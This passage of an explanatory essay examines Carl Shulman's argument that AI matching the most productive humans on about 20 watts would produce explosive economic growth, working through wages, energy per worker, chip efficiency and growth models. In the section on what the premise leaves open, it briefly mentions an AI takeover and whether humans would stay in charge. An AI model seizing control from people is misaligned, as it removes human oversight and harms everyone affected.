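# Would AI that matches the most productive people on a brain's energy supply make the economy explode?

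## The thought experiment and where it comes from

The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the long-run effects of artificial intelligence, has proposed a thought experiment in which AI can do whatever the most productive people can do, using no more power than a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. He argues that the economy would then grow many times faster than it does now and might eventually take only months to double. As far as he can tell, most economists think this would not happen.

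The fullest statement of the idea is *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast interview of more than four hours that Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published on 27 June 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human abilities. Shulman studied philosophy and then law, keeps a low profile, and, according to Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, had been thinking about cheap human-level AI for about 20 years. Wiblin openly admires Shulman but gives much of the interview to objections. Shulman explains the idea for about an hour, then answers six of Wiblin's own doubts and a series of arguments that economists make.

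Shulman had covered some of the material a year earlier, in June 2023, when he talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for about eight hours. The first half, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, deals mainly with the "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI does the research that makes better AI. Shulman gets to factories only late in that half, where he describes people at first doing manual work directed by AI, car plants switching to making robots, and a robot industry that doubles in months. The 2024 interview is mainly about the physical economy. In both interviews, Shulman gives rough figures from memory. For a more formal treatment, he refers listeners to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the objections economists most often raise and tests several of them numerically.

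The best-known wording comes from the written introduction to the 2024 episode, where 80,000 Hours asks what would follow if AI could "accomplish everything that the most productive humans can, using the same energy supply". In the conversation, Shulman talks of computers and robots "at least as good as biology". The difference matters a little because AI equals the best people in the introduction, while Shulman treats their skill as a lower bound. He reasons that a machine with a top professional's skill would also work around the clock and would have trained on more material than anyone could read in thousands of years. He thinks most of his argument would still hold if AI never surpassed the best humans.

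The premise is AI that can do every task the most productive humans can, using about as much energy as a human does. That means about 20 watts for thinking, or about 100 watts where the work also needs a body.

### What the premise includes and what it leaves open

"Every task" covers more than people tend to assume. Shulman says he hears economists object that, however much research AI did, companies would still need marketing, managers or entrepreneurs. He replies that people do these jobs. An AI that can learn any occupation the way people do can learn these too, and one that cannot does not satisfy the premise. The same goes for scientific research and for controlling robots, since people learn to operate bodies and many kinds of machines.

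The claim that AI could never control a robot well contradicts the premise. But someone could accept the premise and still doubt that engineers can build robot hands as dexterous as human ones. Shulman treats this as a separate objection and thinks it is wrong. Even if it were right, he says, the economy would still expand enormously, until every human worker was doing manual work for an AI.

The premise also sets the level of skill, which Shulman puts at the top of the human range because software can be copied. Each new surgeon takes decades to train, but once one AI has a skill, every computer able to run that AI has it too. What a brain equivalent (enough computing to do what one human brain does) can achieve therefore depends on the best software in the world. Instead of the average worker, Shulman has in mind managers, engineers, lawyers and doctors, and above them the few executives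 and AI researchers who earn more than $1,000 an hour.

The energy condition matters because if each artificial mind needed its own power station, AI could match every human skill and still change very little, since hiring a person would be cheaper. We also know that a 20-watt system that does a top engineer's thinking is physically possible, because top engineers' brains already run on that much power.

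This existence proof has a gap, which Shulman comes close to pointing out himself. He told Patel that a brain grows by cell division, that its connections form partly at random, and that nobody can copy a file into it. A computer chip accepts any file, but so far no chip runs human-level thought on a brain's power. The premise combines the brain's efficiency with the chip's capacity for copying, and no existing object has both. That is no reason to think the combination impossible, but the brain is evidence only for the efficiency.

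The premise does not specify when such machines would arrive or how many would exist at the start. A single brain-efficient computer would satisfy it without changing world output, so anyone who predicts rapid growth has to explain how one computer would become billions. The premise also doesn't directly determine how soon companies and governments would put the machines to work, who would own them, or whether people would remain in charge. Total output could rise a hundredfold whether the gains went to everybody or to a handful of shareholders. Shulman considers an AI takeover a serious risk, though not his median outcome, and he thinks the industrial expansion could happen with or without one.

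Imagining the new AI dropped into today's economy overnight is also a simplification. Shulman told Patel that AI with no weakness relative to humans would arrive well after the feedback loop in AI research had started, because weaker systems, cheap enough to run in huge numbers, could already speed up the research. By the time anyone built the AI in the premise, the economy might have changed a lot.

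### Why the conditional deserves its own answer

Whether such AI will exist is mostly a question for computer scientists, and what it would do to growth is largely one for economists. Someone could accept all of Shulman's reasoning about the technology's effects while thinking it is a century away, or reject that reasoning while expecting the technology within five years. Shulman complains that economists sometimes dismiss the possibility of the technology because its economic consequences would be too large.

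People find it hard to keep to the hypothetical. Shulman describes several conversations with capable economists who told him explosive growth could not happen. They had been assuming AI would fail at many jobs, and some changed their views considerably once they considered the case he meant. Others, he says, prefer not to discuss such AI because it is so far from current technology. These are his recollections of arguments he took part in, so we can't tell from them how common the mistake is. He adds that AI researchers make the same mistake in survey comments, answering about something close to existing systems.

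One weakness of the conditional is that it can settle the question in advance if it assumes enough. If we assume AI can do every task, no task can be what holds growth back. A sceptic then has to look for limits in raw materials, in processes that take a fixed time, in law, or in customers who insist on a human being. A sceptic may also accept the conditional but doubt its relevance, because they expect the world to spend decades with AI that can do most jobs but not the rest.

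Even so, the answer bears on decisions that governments face before anyone knows whether such AI will come. Shulman worries mainly about how much time people would have to respond. Legislatures and diplomats could react as events unfolded if AI took 20 years to go from a small share of economic and scientific activity to the overwhelming majority of it, but they would have to prepare beforehand if it took two. As an example, he suggests tracking where advanced AI chips are, so that governments could regulate their use if necessary. The registers, treaties and means of enforcement would take years to set up, so a state that waited for clear evidence of rapid growth might act too late.

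Shulman also gives a forecast. Wiblin asked him for the probability that the world goes through a transition of the kind Shulman describes, or that one clearly begins within the next 20 years, which from 2024 means by about 2044. Shulman answered that it was "more likely than not", without offering a calculation. For the transition to begin, the AI has to arrive and the economy has to respond. If the chance of both is above one half, then the chance that the AI arrives in time and the chance that growth takes off given its arrival must each be above one half, probably by some margin. If the first were 70%, for instance, the second would have to exceed 71%. This fits with what he says next, that he is unsure how far AI could improve itself through better software alone but relatively confident that a period of very rapid growth would come at some point along the way.

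### Growth rates, doubling times and watts

Gross domestic product (GDP), also called output here, is the value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Growth means growth in real GDP, which excludes the effect of rising prices. GDP weights each good or service by its price, so if AI made legal advice ten thousand times more plentiful and its price collapsed, GDP would not rise as though each extra hour of advice were still worth a lawyer's present fee. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth concerns this effect.

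Growth compounds, so doubling time is often easier to grasp than a percentage. If output grows at a steady annual rate g, with 3% written as 0.03, the doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Small differences in the rate become very large differences in the result:

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times as large |
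| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times as large |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times as large |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times as large |

Explosive growth means that world output grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Shulman takes this threshold from Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI could transform the economy, and he excludes one-off rebounds such as the recovery from a pandemic. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary and far below what Shulman expects. He thinks the economy could plausibly double in well under a year, and one that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after twelve months. Someone can therefore think Shulman's numbers are much too high and still believe in explosive growth.

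The IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world growth at around 3.3% in recent years, which gives a doubling time of about 21 years. The IMF's October forecasts, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), were 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. In the interview, Wiblin gives 5% a year and a doubling every 15 years, which is too fast by these figures, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

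A watt measures power, the rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 20-watt brain uses 480 watt-hours a day, or about 175 kilowatt-hours (thousands of watt-hours) a year. Electricity companies charge by the kilowatt-hour, so the cost of running an artificial mind depends on its watts and how long it runs. The number of minds a power station can support at once depends only on watts.

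### The two main answers

People who expect explosive growth argue that growth is limited today because investment can't increase the number of workers. When a country builds more factories without having more workers, each new factory adds less than the one before, and the world's population grows by only about 1% a year. Under the premise, computers and robots do the work, so investment can increase labour by building more of them. Output could then go into more machines, which would produce more output, while a vast number of artificial researchers improved the technology. A January 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, the subject of the podcast *Will AI transform economic growth?*, focuses on research, where automation could offset the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. Others expect growth to speed up slowly. The things AI made abundant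 would become cheap, spending would shift to whatever AI could not speed up, and slow growth there would hold back the whole economy. Shulman recalls hearing that even a billion times as many scientists might raise growth only from 4% to 6%. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Part of that range comes from disagreement about how soon capable AI will arrive, which the premise removes, and the rest comes from disagreement about how economies work.

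## What a mind on twenty watts would cost, and how many there could be

Shulman's arithmetic starts with what skilled people earn. In the 80,000 Hours interview he points out that millions of Americans make more than $100 an hour, and he uses that as the wage of one brain equivalent running the best software. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a computer running around the clock works 8,760. At the professional's rate, a year of its work would cost

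8,760 × $100 = $876,000

Then he brings in energy. He allows a million watts for every person alive, roughly each person's share if humanity captured 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 20 watts each, that runs 50,000 brain equivalents per person, and

50,000 × $876,000 = $43.8 billion

a year for every human being. Shulman says "more than $50 billion". He had just called $876,000 "close to a million dollars", which probably explains the 50. His energy figures could also justify it, because 5% of the sunlight divided among 8 billion people is nearer 1.25 million watts each, enough for about $55 billion of work. If the work needed bodies, a million watts would run 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts apiece.

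### Why the $44 billion is not an income

The world now produces roughly $15,000 per person a year, so $44 billion would be about three million times as much. Shulman doesn't forecast that. His figure is "at today's prices", and the price of skilled work would fall as it became abundant. Someone with 50,000 tireless AI professionals would give them the most valuable work first, then less and less valuable work, until an extra hour was worth hardly more than the cost of running the machine.

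At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a 20-watt mind would use a fifth of a cent of electricity an hour. The 50,000 minds per person would together use a million watts, which costs $100 an hour, the wage of a single professional. If competition pushed the price of their work down to the cost of the electricity, a year of it would sell for $876,000 per person instead of $44 billion. That is still nearly 60 times what the world now produces per person, but it could fall further, since electricity would probably get cheaper too if there were hundreds of times more of it.

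Shulman's own example is human computers, the people who did arithmetic for a living before electronic machines. The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic for almost nothing, but nobody earns a billion times the old wages from it, because extra arithmetic became less valuable as its supply outgrew that of everything else people needed. He roughly estimates that each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. At that rate, a billionfold increase in computing (30 doublings) raises revenue only 64-fold (six doublings).

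He expects the ratio to climb from one-fifth towards one, or beyond, as computers learn to do more of the economy's tasks. Doubling the number of AI workers who can do everything would then roughly double output once investment caught up, just as doubling a country's population would. The $44 billion figure doesn't test this prediction, because the calculation holds the price of skilled work fixed.

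### Watts per worker

If an AI matched the most productive people but needed more power than a brain, the effect on cost would be quite different from the effect on how many such AIs there could be.

To count how many such workers the world could run, we need its total energy use. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives 177,000 terawatt-hours for 2024, counting all fuels, not just electricity. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts), or about 2,400 watts per person. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, reaches the same total from 620 exajoules.

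| Power per worker | Electricity per hour at $0.10 per kWh | Workers that today's world energy use could run | Workers per person alive | Electricity price at which power alone costs $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | $0.002 | 1 trillion | about 120 | $5,000 per kWh |
| 1 kW | $0.10 | 20 billion | about 2.4 | $100 per kWh |
| 10 kW | $1 | 2 billion | 1 for every 4 people | $10 per kWh |
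| 1 MW | $100 | 20 million | 1 for every 400 people | $0.10 per kWh |

An AI could use 50,000 times as much power as a brain, or a megawatt, before its electricity cost as much as a professional's wage. At 10 kilowatts, 500 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost only a dollar an hour. An AI could therefore be very inefficient and still cheap to run, but inefficiency would limit how many could run at once. At a megawatt each, all the world's energy would run 20 million of them, with nothing left for heating, transport or food. Because they never stop, they would work as many hours as about 88 million full-time employees, roughly two-thirds as many as the United States has.

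The worker counts in the table are also generous, because only about a fifth of the world's energy now takes the form of electricity and no society could spend all its energy on thinking. One per cent of the world's energy is a more useful benchmark, and would run 10 billion minds at 20 watts each, 200 million at a kilowatt, 20 million at 10 kilowatts or 200,000 at a megawatt.

Even if the world's total energy supply stayed fixed, diverting one per cent of it to AIs that each ran on 20 watts would add the working hours of about 44 billion full-time employees, all as skilled as the best people alive. That is more than ten times the present human workforce. If each AI needed 10 kilowatts, the same one per cent would add only two or three per cent to the hours people work today. Fixed energy would limit physical production much more, since smelting metal and moving freight take energy however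 well they are managed. But the supply of thinking could still increase enormously, provided the AIs were nearly as efficient as a brain.

The cost column assumes that electricity stays at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, but the price could rise. If a 10-kilowatt AI did work worth $100 an hour, its owner could pay up to $10 per kilowatt-hour and would outbid almost everybody else. Great demand for inefficient AI would therefore raise the price of power before it lowered the price of skilled work. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, so at 20 watts the price of an hour's thinking would depend almost entirely on the price of the chip.

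### How much computing a brain does

Which row of the table describes present technology depends on how much computing a brain does. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one multiplication or addition. Neurons don't do arithmetic in this sense, so researchers must decide which events in the brain to count as operations, and their answers differ enormously.

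Sharma attributes most of the spread to which brain processes are counted. Counting only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The figure rises towards 10¹⁷ if we add the processing in each neuron's branches before it fires, and then the slower chemical activity around the neurons. Sharma settles on 10¹⁶ and warns that it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses 10¹⁵, from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Shulman's estimate is close to this, since he thinks an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, roughly equals a human brain in FLOP/s.

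Some estimates are far higher. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The lower number comes from assuming that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fires a thousand times a second and that each firing takes a thousand operations. That rate is close to the fastest a neuron can fire, and most neurons fire far less often, so this looks like a ceiling on what the brain could do.

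The widest range appears in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which cites an older estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the simulation has to include. At the top of that range, a single mind on present chips would need about 50,000 times the world's energy supply. But the premise is only that a machine does the work as well as a person, and it can do that without copying a person's neurons, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than we do without simulating a brain. The huge figures measure how hard it is to imitate brain tissue on a chip, so I see little reason to use them here.

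Running a mind requires enough memory as well as brain-level FLOP/s. Shulman says an H100 has less memory than a brain, so in practice companies link many chips. A thousand of them can hold a very large model and run it thousands of times as often as a brain could. "One chip per mind" is therefore an average over a big cluster, and a single chip couldn't do one person's thinking by itself.

### How close the hardware is in 2026

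A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Chips nearly match that by manufacturers' figures. Sharma lists Nvidia's B200 at about 4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, so it would need about 25 watts for the same computing. This comparison favors the chip in three ways. It uses the lowest common estimate for the brain, the chip's least precise arithmetic (four bits per number), and a "sparse" rating, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. At 16 bits, the same chip's rating is ten times lower.

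Real workloads do worse than any of these ratings because chips wait for data and need cooling. Sharma's working figure for 2026, after such losses, is 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency a brain equivalent needs:

- 1 kilowatt if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- 10 kilowatts if it does 10¹⁶
- 100 kilowatts if it does 10¹⁷

So the middle rows of the table describe present hardware, which needs roughly 50 to 500 times the brain's power, and possibly 5,000 times.

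On Sharma's central estimates, the entire world energy supply would run about two billion brain equivalents, fewer than the number of people alive. Sharma seems too optimistic, then, in concluding that today's energy supply could support far more machine thinking than we now have, so that physical capacity isn't what limits it.

The computers that exist could run far fewer. *AI energy use*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for 30 million brain equivalents at a kilowatt each, or three million at 10 kilowatts. Counting chips gives a similar answer, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025. The blog Strange Loop Canon estimates that about 40 million human-level AIs could be working day and night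 by about 2030, assuming that one H100 drawing 500 watts can run each of them. Shiller expects hundreds of millions of "digital minds" by the early 2030s, but most of those would be things like virtual friends and personal secretaries rather than full-time engineers.

Tens of millions of workers would add little to a world workforce of more than three billion, but they could transform a small profession. The 80,000 Hours introduction describes a scenario in which the supply of outstanding AI researchers grows from 10,000 to 10 million. At a kilowatt each, 10 million researchers would need 10 gigawatts, a third of the AI capacity at the end of 2025. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need 100 gigawatts, about what Ostrovsky says American AI data centres could demand by the end of the decade if present trends continue.

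### What AI agents use now

Researchers have also measured the energy that existing AI systems use, though none of these systems can do a professional's whole job. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the power of an entire server while an AI agent worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The server had two Nvidia processors and ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. It drew 1,406 watts on average and used 0.83 kilowatt-hours per task, so each attempt took about 35 minutes and used about eight cents' worth of electricity.

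Much of that power didn't go toward the agent's thinking. The AI processors used only 56% of it, and they sat almost idle whenever the agent was running tests or searching files. When Luo and colleagues had the same server answer ordinary chat requests, it handled up to about 20 at once on nearly the same total power, or roughly 70 watts per conversation. Energy per token (a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word) was 63 times lower than for the single agent. We shouldn't expect agents to get the whole saving, because chat is easier work with less text to reread at each step. But watts per worker clearly depend a great deal on how many workers share a machine.

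A laptop can already run a coding agent on about as much power as a brain uses. In *AgentStop* (2026), a failed attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task used about 3 watt-hours, and attempts lasted up to eight or ten minutes. That is around 20 watts, or more if the typical attempt was shorter. The agent solved only 18.8% of the tasks, so it did not match a professional's ability.

Energy figures for the most capable models are estimates, because companies publish little about their energy use. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 uses 6.7 milliwatt-hours per token of output and GPT-5.3-codex uses 2.4. Writing 50 tokens a second without a break, Claude Opus 4.6 would use about 1,200 watts and GPT-5.3-codex about 440. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates the electricity behind one programmer's use of Claude Code, which Hunner (2026) reports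 as about 1,300 watt-hours a day. Spread over eight hours, that is about 160 watts, and the day's electricity costs 13 cents. The programmer still had to decide what to ask for and check the results.

All these figures fall between about 20 watts and 1.4 kilowatts, far below the megawatt at which electricity would cost as much as a professional. An AI able to do the whole job might well need more power, but its electricity bill wouldn't matter much unless it used several hundred times as much as the most power-intensive of these systems.

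Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. If that pace continued from 2026, chips would close a 50-fold gap with the brain in about 12 years, a 500-fold gap in about 18 and a 5,000-fold gap in about 25.

Progress from the chips themselves may slow. Epoch AI says the industry has already taken most of the easy gains from less precise arithmetic by going from 32 bits per number to eight or four. Sharma points out that Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, doesn't clearly do more operations per unit of energy than its predecessor, because its power draw roughly doubled. Most of Rubin's advantage comes from moving data faster.

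Software has been improving much faster than chips. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy an AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. A tenfold annual improvement can't last for decades. So far, people have also used much of the saving for harder tasks, which according to the IEA can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

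So AI will quite likely match the skill of the best people some years before it matches the energy efficiency of their brains. The first AI with that skill would then be cheap to run, but there would be millions of copies rather than billions.

### Counting the whole person

Comparing a chip with a 20-watt brain arguably understates the energy a person needs to work, because the brain depends on a body that uses about 100 watts day and night, from childhood through old age. Over 80 years that comes to about 70,000 kilowatt-hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours. Spread over those hours, the lifetime total is equivalent to about 880 watts, roughly the same as an AI that needs a kilowatt, even without counting the energy it takes to grow the food.

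Whether to count the energy used to raise and school a person depends on the question. If a company replaces an accountant with an AI, the accountant still eats, so the AI's electricity adds to the world's energy use, and the energy of the accountant's childhood is irrelevant. The energy of raising a person does matter if we ask what it would take to add one more skilled worker to the world, because another human needs about 20 years of food and schooling before doing any skilled work.

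A fair count also has to include the machine's power overheads. Epoch AI finds that the main processors use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, with the rest going to cooling and other equipment. The brain uses an even smaller share of the body's power, 20 watts out of 100.

Training an AI also takes energy, as raising a person does. Our World in Data cites an estimate of 0.31 terawatt-hours for training Grok 4, a large model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. A human body running at 100 watts uses about 19,000 kilowatt-hours by the age of 22, so the training took as much energy as raising 16,000 people. But one training run serves every copy of the model. Shared among a million copies, it comes to 310 kilowatt-hours each, about what a human body uses in four months. Ostrovsky adds that companies spend many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models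 as on the final training run. Even if that multiplied the energy by ten, each copy's share would be about a sixth of what one person uses growing up.

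## The case that growth would explode

The argument for very fast growth starts from the formula that economists most often use to describe production:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, L is the number of workers, and K is capital, meaning things made to produce other things, such as factories, lorries and computers. A is technology, or how much an economy gets out of a given amount of capital and labour. The exponents reflect how rich countries divide their income, with roughly a third going to the owners of capital and two-thirds to workers. If capital and labour both double, output doubles, since a second set of factories with a second set of workers can produce as much as the first.

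If only capital doubles, output rises by just 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. But upkeep costs double, since twice as many machines wear out each year. Investment comes out of output, so as a country adds capital, replacing old machines takes a growing share of its investment until nothing is left for additional ones. After that, output can grow only through better technology or more workers. Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it. Capital is accumulable, but the human workforce mostly isn't.

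Suppose a rich country has $180,000 of output and $540,000 of capital per worker. People invest 25% of output, and 10% of capital wears out each year. Investment is then $45,000 per worker, but replacing the worn-out capital would take $54,000, so the capital stock shrinks. If technology stood still, the country would settle at about $411,000 of capital and $164,000 of output per worker. But rich countries have kept growing because they keep finding ways to make each worker more productive, at a rate of about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models of AI (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025).

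### When investment can buy workers

Under the premise, a company can buy a machine that does a worker's job. The machine is capital, because investment pays for it, but it does the work of labour. Sensible buyers would split their money so that the last dollar spent on equipment earned as much as the last dollar spent on machine workers. With the exponents above, that means a third for equipment and two-thirds for workers. Once machines greatly outnumber people, doubling total investment doubles both inputs, and output doubles with them. Output is then proportional to total capital, and

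growth rate = saving rate × output per dollar of capital − depreciation rate

where depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. None of the three terms on the right gets worse as the economy expands. A country that grows at 11% when it is rich will still grow at 11% when it is ten times richer.

We can work this out for the country above. Say a machine worker costs $50,000 and does exactly what an average worker does. Its owner gives it $25,000 of equipment, so the pair costs $75,000. That is less than a twentieth of the equipment a human worker has now, and each machine worker produces correspondingly less:

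$180,000 × (25,000 / 540,000)^(1/3) ≈ $64,600

Dividing by $75,000 gives 86 cents of output per dollar of capital, so growth is 0.25 × 0.86 − 0.10, or about 11.5% a year. That is several times faster than any rich country grows today, but well short of 30%.

The machine in the premise is better than this. It works around the clock, so it does the work of 4.4 average workers before counting any difference in skill. The average worker in this example earns $60 an hour, and Shulman's skilled professionals earn $100 or more.

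| What the $50,000 machine does | Average workers it equals | Output per dollar of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average worker's job, for a human's hours | 1 | $0.86 | 11.5% |
| The same job around the clock | 4.4 | $2.31 | 48% |
| The job of a $100-an-hour professional, around the clock | 7.3 | $3.24 | 71% |
| The job of someone 3.4 times as productive as average, around the clock | 15 | $5.24 | 121% |

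At 121% a year, the economy would more than double annually. Assuming that AI matches the most productive people therefore makes a large difference to the answer, although tireless average workers would be enough for explosive growth at this price. The bottom rows are also based on the assumption that one excellent worker can replace a fixed number of average ones, however many of each there are. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it isn't true of a design office or an operating theatre.

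Growth would eventually settle at these rates, but it would be faster at first because a rich country already owns far more equipment than cheap new workers need. If all of the first year's investment went into average machine workers, the $45,000 saved per person would buy 0.9 of a machine each. The next year, the country would have 90% more labour and slightly less equipment, and output would be 48% higher. Output would then rise by another 35% and 27% in the following two years. So even the weakest machine in the table could bring a few years of explosive growth if manufacturers could supply almost one per human worker in a year without raising the price, which they are nowhere near able to do now.

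The saving rate is one of two assumptions that could easily be wrong. In the 11.5% case, owners of capital earn a return of about 76% a year after depreciation, which might tempt people to save much more. At a saving rate of 50%, growth would be 33%. Or people might feel so rich that they saved less. Trammell and Korinek think either could happen, but they show that under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving couldn't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating as long as the machines kept improving.

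The other is depreciation, since computer chips go out of date much faster than buildings. If machine workers lost 30% of their value each year, the 11.5% would turn into a slight decline, while the 121% would fall only to about 108%. Growth therefore depends heavily on how much work a dollar's worth of machine can do.

### What a machine worker would have to cost

In the same country, with the original 10% depreciation, a company would find an average machine worker worth buying at any price up to about $1.08 million. A worker who adds $120,000 a year earns an 11% return on that sum, the same as ordinary equipment. But at that price the machines wouldn't earn enough to fund their own multiplication. For growth to continue through investment alone, the price would have to be below about $158,000, and for growth above 30%, below about $20,000.

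So companies could start replacing people long before growth took off. Trammell and Korinek argue that if wages keep rising, machines that can do everything will eventually be worth building whatever they cost, even if engineers never make them cheaper.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu derive a similar threshold from American data, using $70 trillion of capital, 165 million workers and a labour share of 70%. They find that growth exceeds 30% if a machine equal to an average worker costs less than

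$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. They put the machine's cost at $15,000, assuming that a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and using the price of an H100 chip. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, and many Western countries have saved that much.

The $15,000 seems to be in the wrong units. It is the cost of one year of the machine's work, because the calculation spreads the chip's price over three years, but the formula should use the machine's purchase price. Erdil and Besiroglu also allow $30,000 for three years of electricity, roughly ten times the cost of running a one-kilowatt chip at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The two errors nearly cancel. On their own assumptions, a $30,000 chip does the computing of about 1.6 brains, so a machine worker costs nearly $19,000 and the saving rate has to be 23% instead of 20%.

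Rapid chip depreciation would weaken Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate more. Their formula treats depreciation as negligible, but they acknowledge in a footnote that at 30% a year the saving rate would have to double to 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached. The brain's computing power matters even more. If the brain does 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a machine worker costs ten times as much, and they consider explosive growth unlikely at current prices. But they expect those prices to fall by a factor of ten or a hundred if the AI takes one or two decades to arrive.

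But Erdil and Besiroglu assume a machine that only equals the average worker. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s the hardware costs about $190,000. If it does the work of 15 people, that is about $12,500 per average worker, under the $20,000 threshold, and growth would be about 30% even if the chips lost 30% of their value a year. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s the hardware would cost $125,000 per average worker, and growth would be slow. The case for explosive growth therefore holds at the middle estimate of the brain's computing if AI matches the most productive people, but at the high estimate it holds only if chips get cheaper first. These figures exclude the cost of a body, and an industrial robot costs on the order of $100,000.

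### If output didn't quite double

The calculations so far assume that output doubles when capital and labour both double. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (2001) deliberately made the less favourable assumption that doubling every input, including computers and education, raises output by only about 71%. Hanson also assumed that human labour receives a quarter of output and computers 2%, that general technology improves by 1% a year, and that the price of computers halves every two years.

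In Hanson's model, the economy grows at 4.3% a year while people do the work. Once machines can replace them, labour's quarter of output shifts to computers, whose price is falling fast, and growth rises to an instantaneous rate of 45% a year. That compounds to about 57% over a year and doubles the economy every 18 months. If customers still insisted on people for a fifth of the work that humans had done, the economy would double every 27 months, which only just counts as explosive growth.

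Most of this growth comes from cheaper computers. If computer prices stop falling in Hanson's formula, growth with machine intelligence drops back to 4.3%. Adding machines can't sustain rapid growth by itself in a model where doubling the inputs yields much less than double the output. How much less it would yield in reality depends on how important inputs that nobody can make more of are, such as land and minerals.

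Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources account for less than 5% of output and that the share isn't clearly rising. In their model with a fixed supply of land, the growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of output that goes to inputs that can't be accumulated. Today that share is about two-thirds, mostly labour, so 1% progress yields 1.5% growth. If land were the only such input, the share would be 5%, and the same progress would yield 20% growth. A fixed supply of land therefore stops growth from accelerating through investment alone, but still allows growth more than ten times faster than before. The 5% share is for an economy of roughly the present size, and it could rise if resources became scarce.

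In the April 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, supposes that the world has 100 million AIs able to do any human job and that their number doubles every year. A hundred million is about the number of top AI chips likely to exist by 2030. Cunningham says that, with a two-thirds labour share, doubling the labour force raises GDP by a third, but the correct figure is 59%, since 2^(2/3) is 1.59.

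The one-third figure is closer to right for the first few years, but for a different reason. If all the AIs worked in the United States alongside 165 million people, doubling their number from 100 million to 200 million would raise the total labour force by only 38%. With capital fixed and the AIs doubling every year, output would rise by about 24% that year, 34% the next and 43% the year after, approaching 59% as the AIs came to outnumber the people. As capital caught up, the economy would double about once a year, as Cunningham concludes.

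Cunningham also answers the objection that companies take decades to adopt new technology. He considers a case where actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, a rate that would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. Because potential output is doubling annually, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years, and 3.5% of a gap that big is more than the entire original economy. Actual output would by then be nearly three times its starting level and growing by more than half annually. Slow adoption would therefore delay explosive growth by a few years without preventing it. This answer depends on the assumption that potential output keeps doubling, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

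Treating machines as extra people raises a more basic worry. When a population doubles, it can build a second copy of its economy, with twice as many homes and diners. Adding machine workers doesn't add customers, so explosive growth would require an enormous rise in output per person. It may be harder to give one person a hundred times as much than to give a hundred people the usual amount each. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, particularly if AI doesn't speed up research. But they reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply GDP many times over without any new inventions.

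### Machines that improve technology

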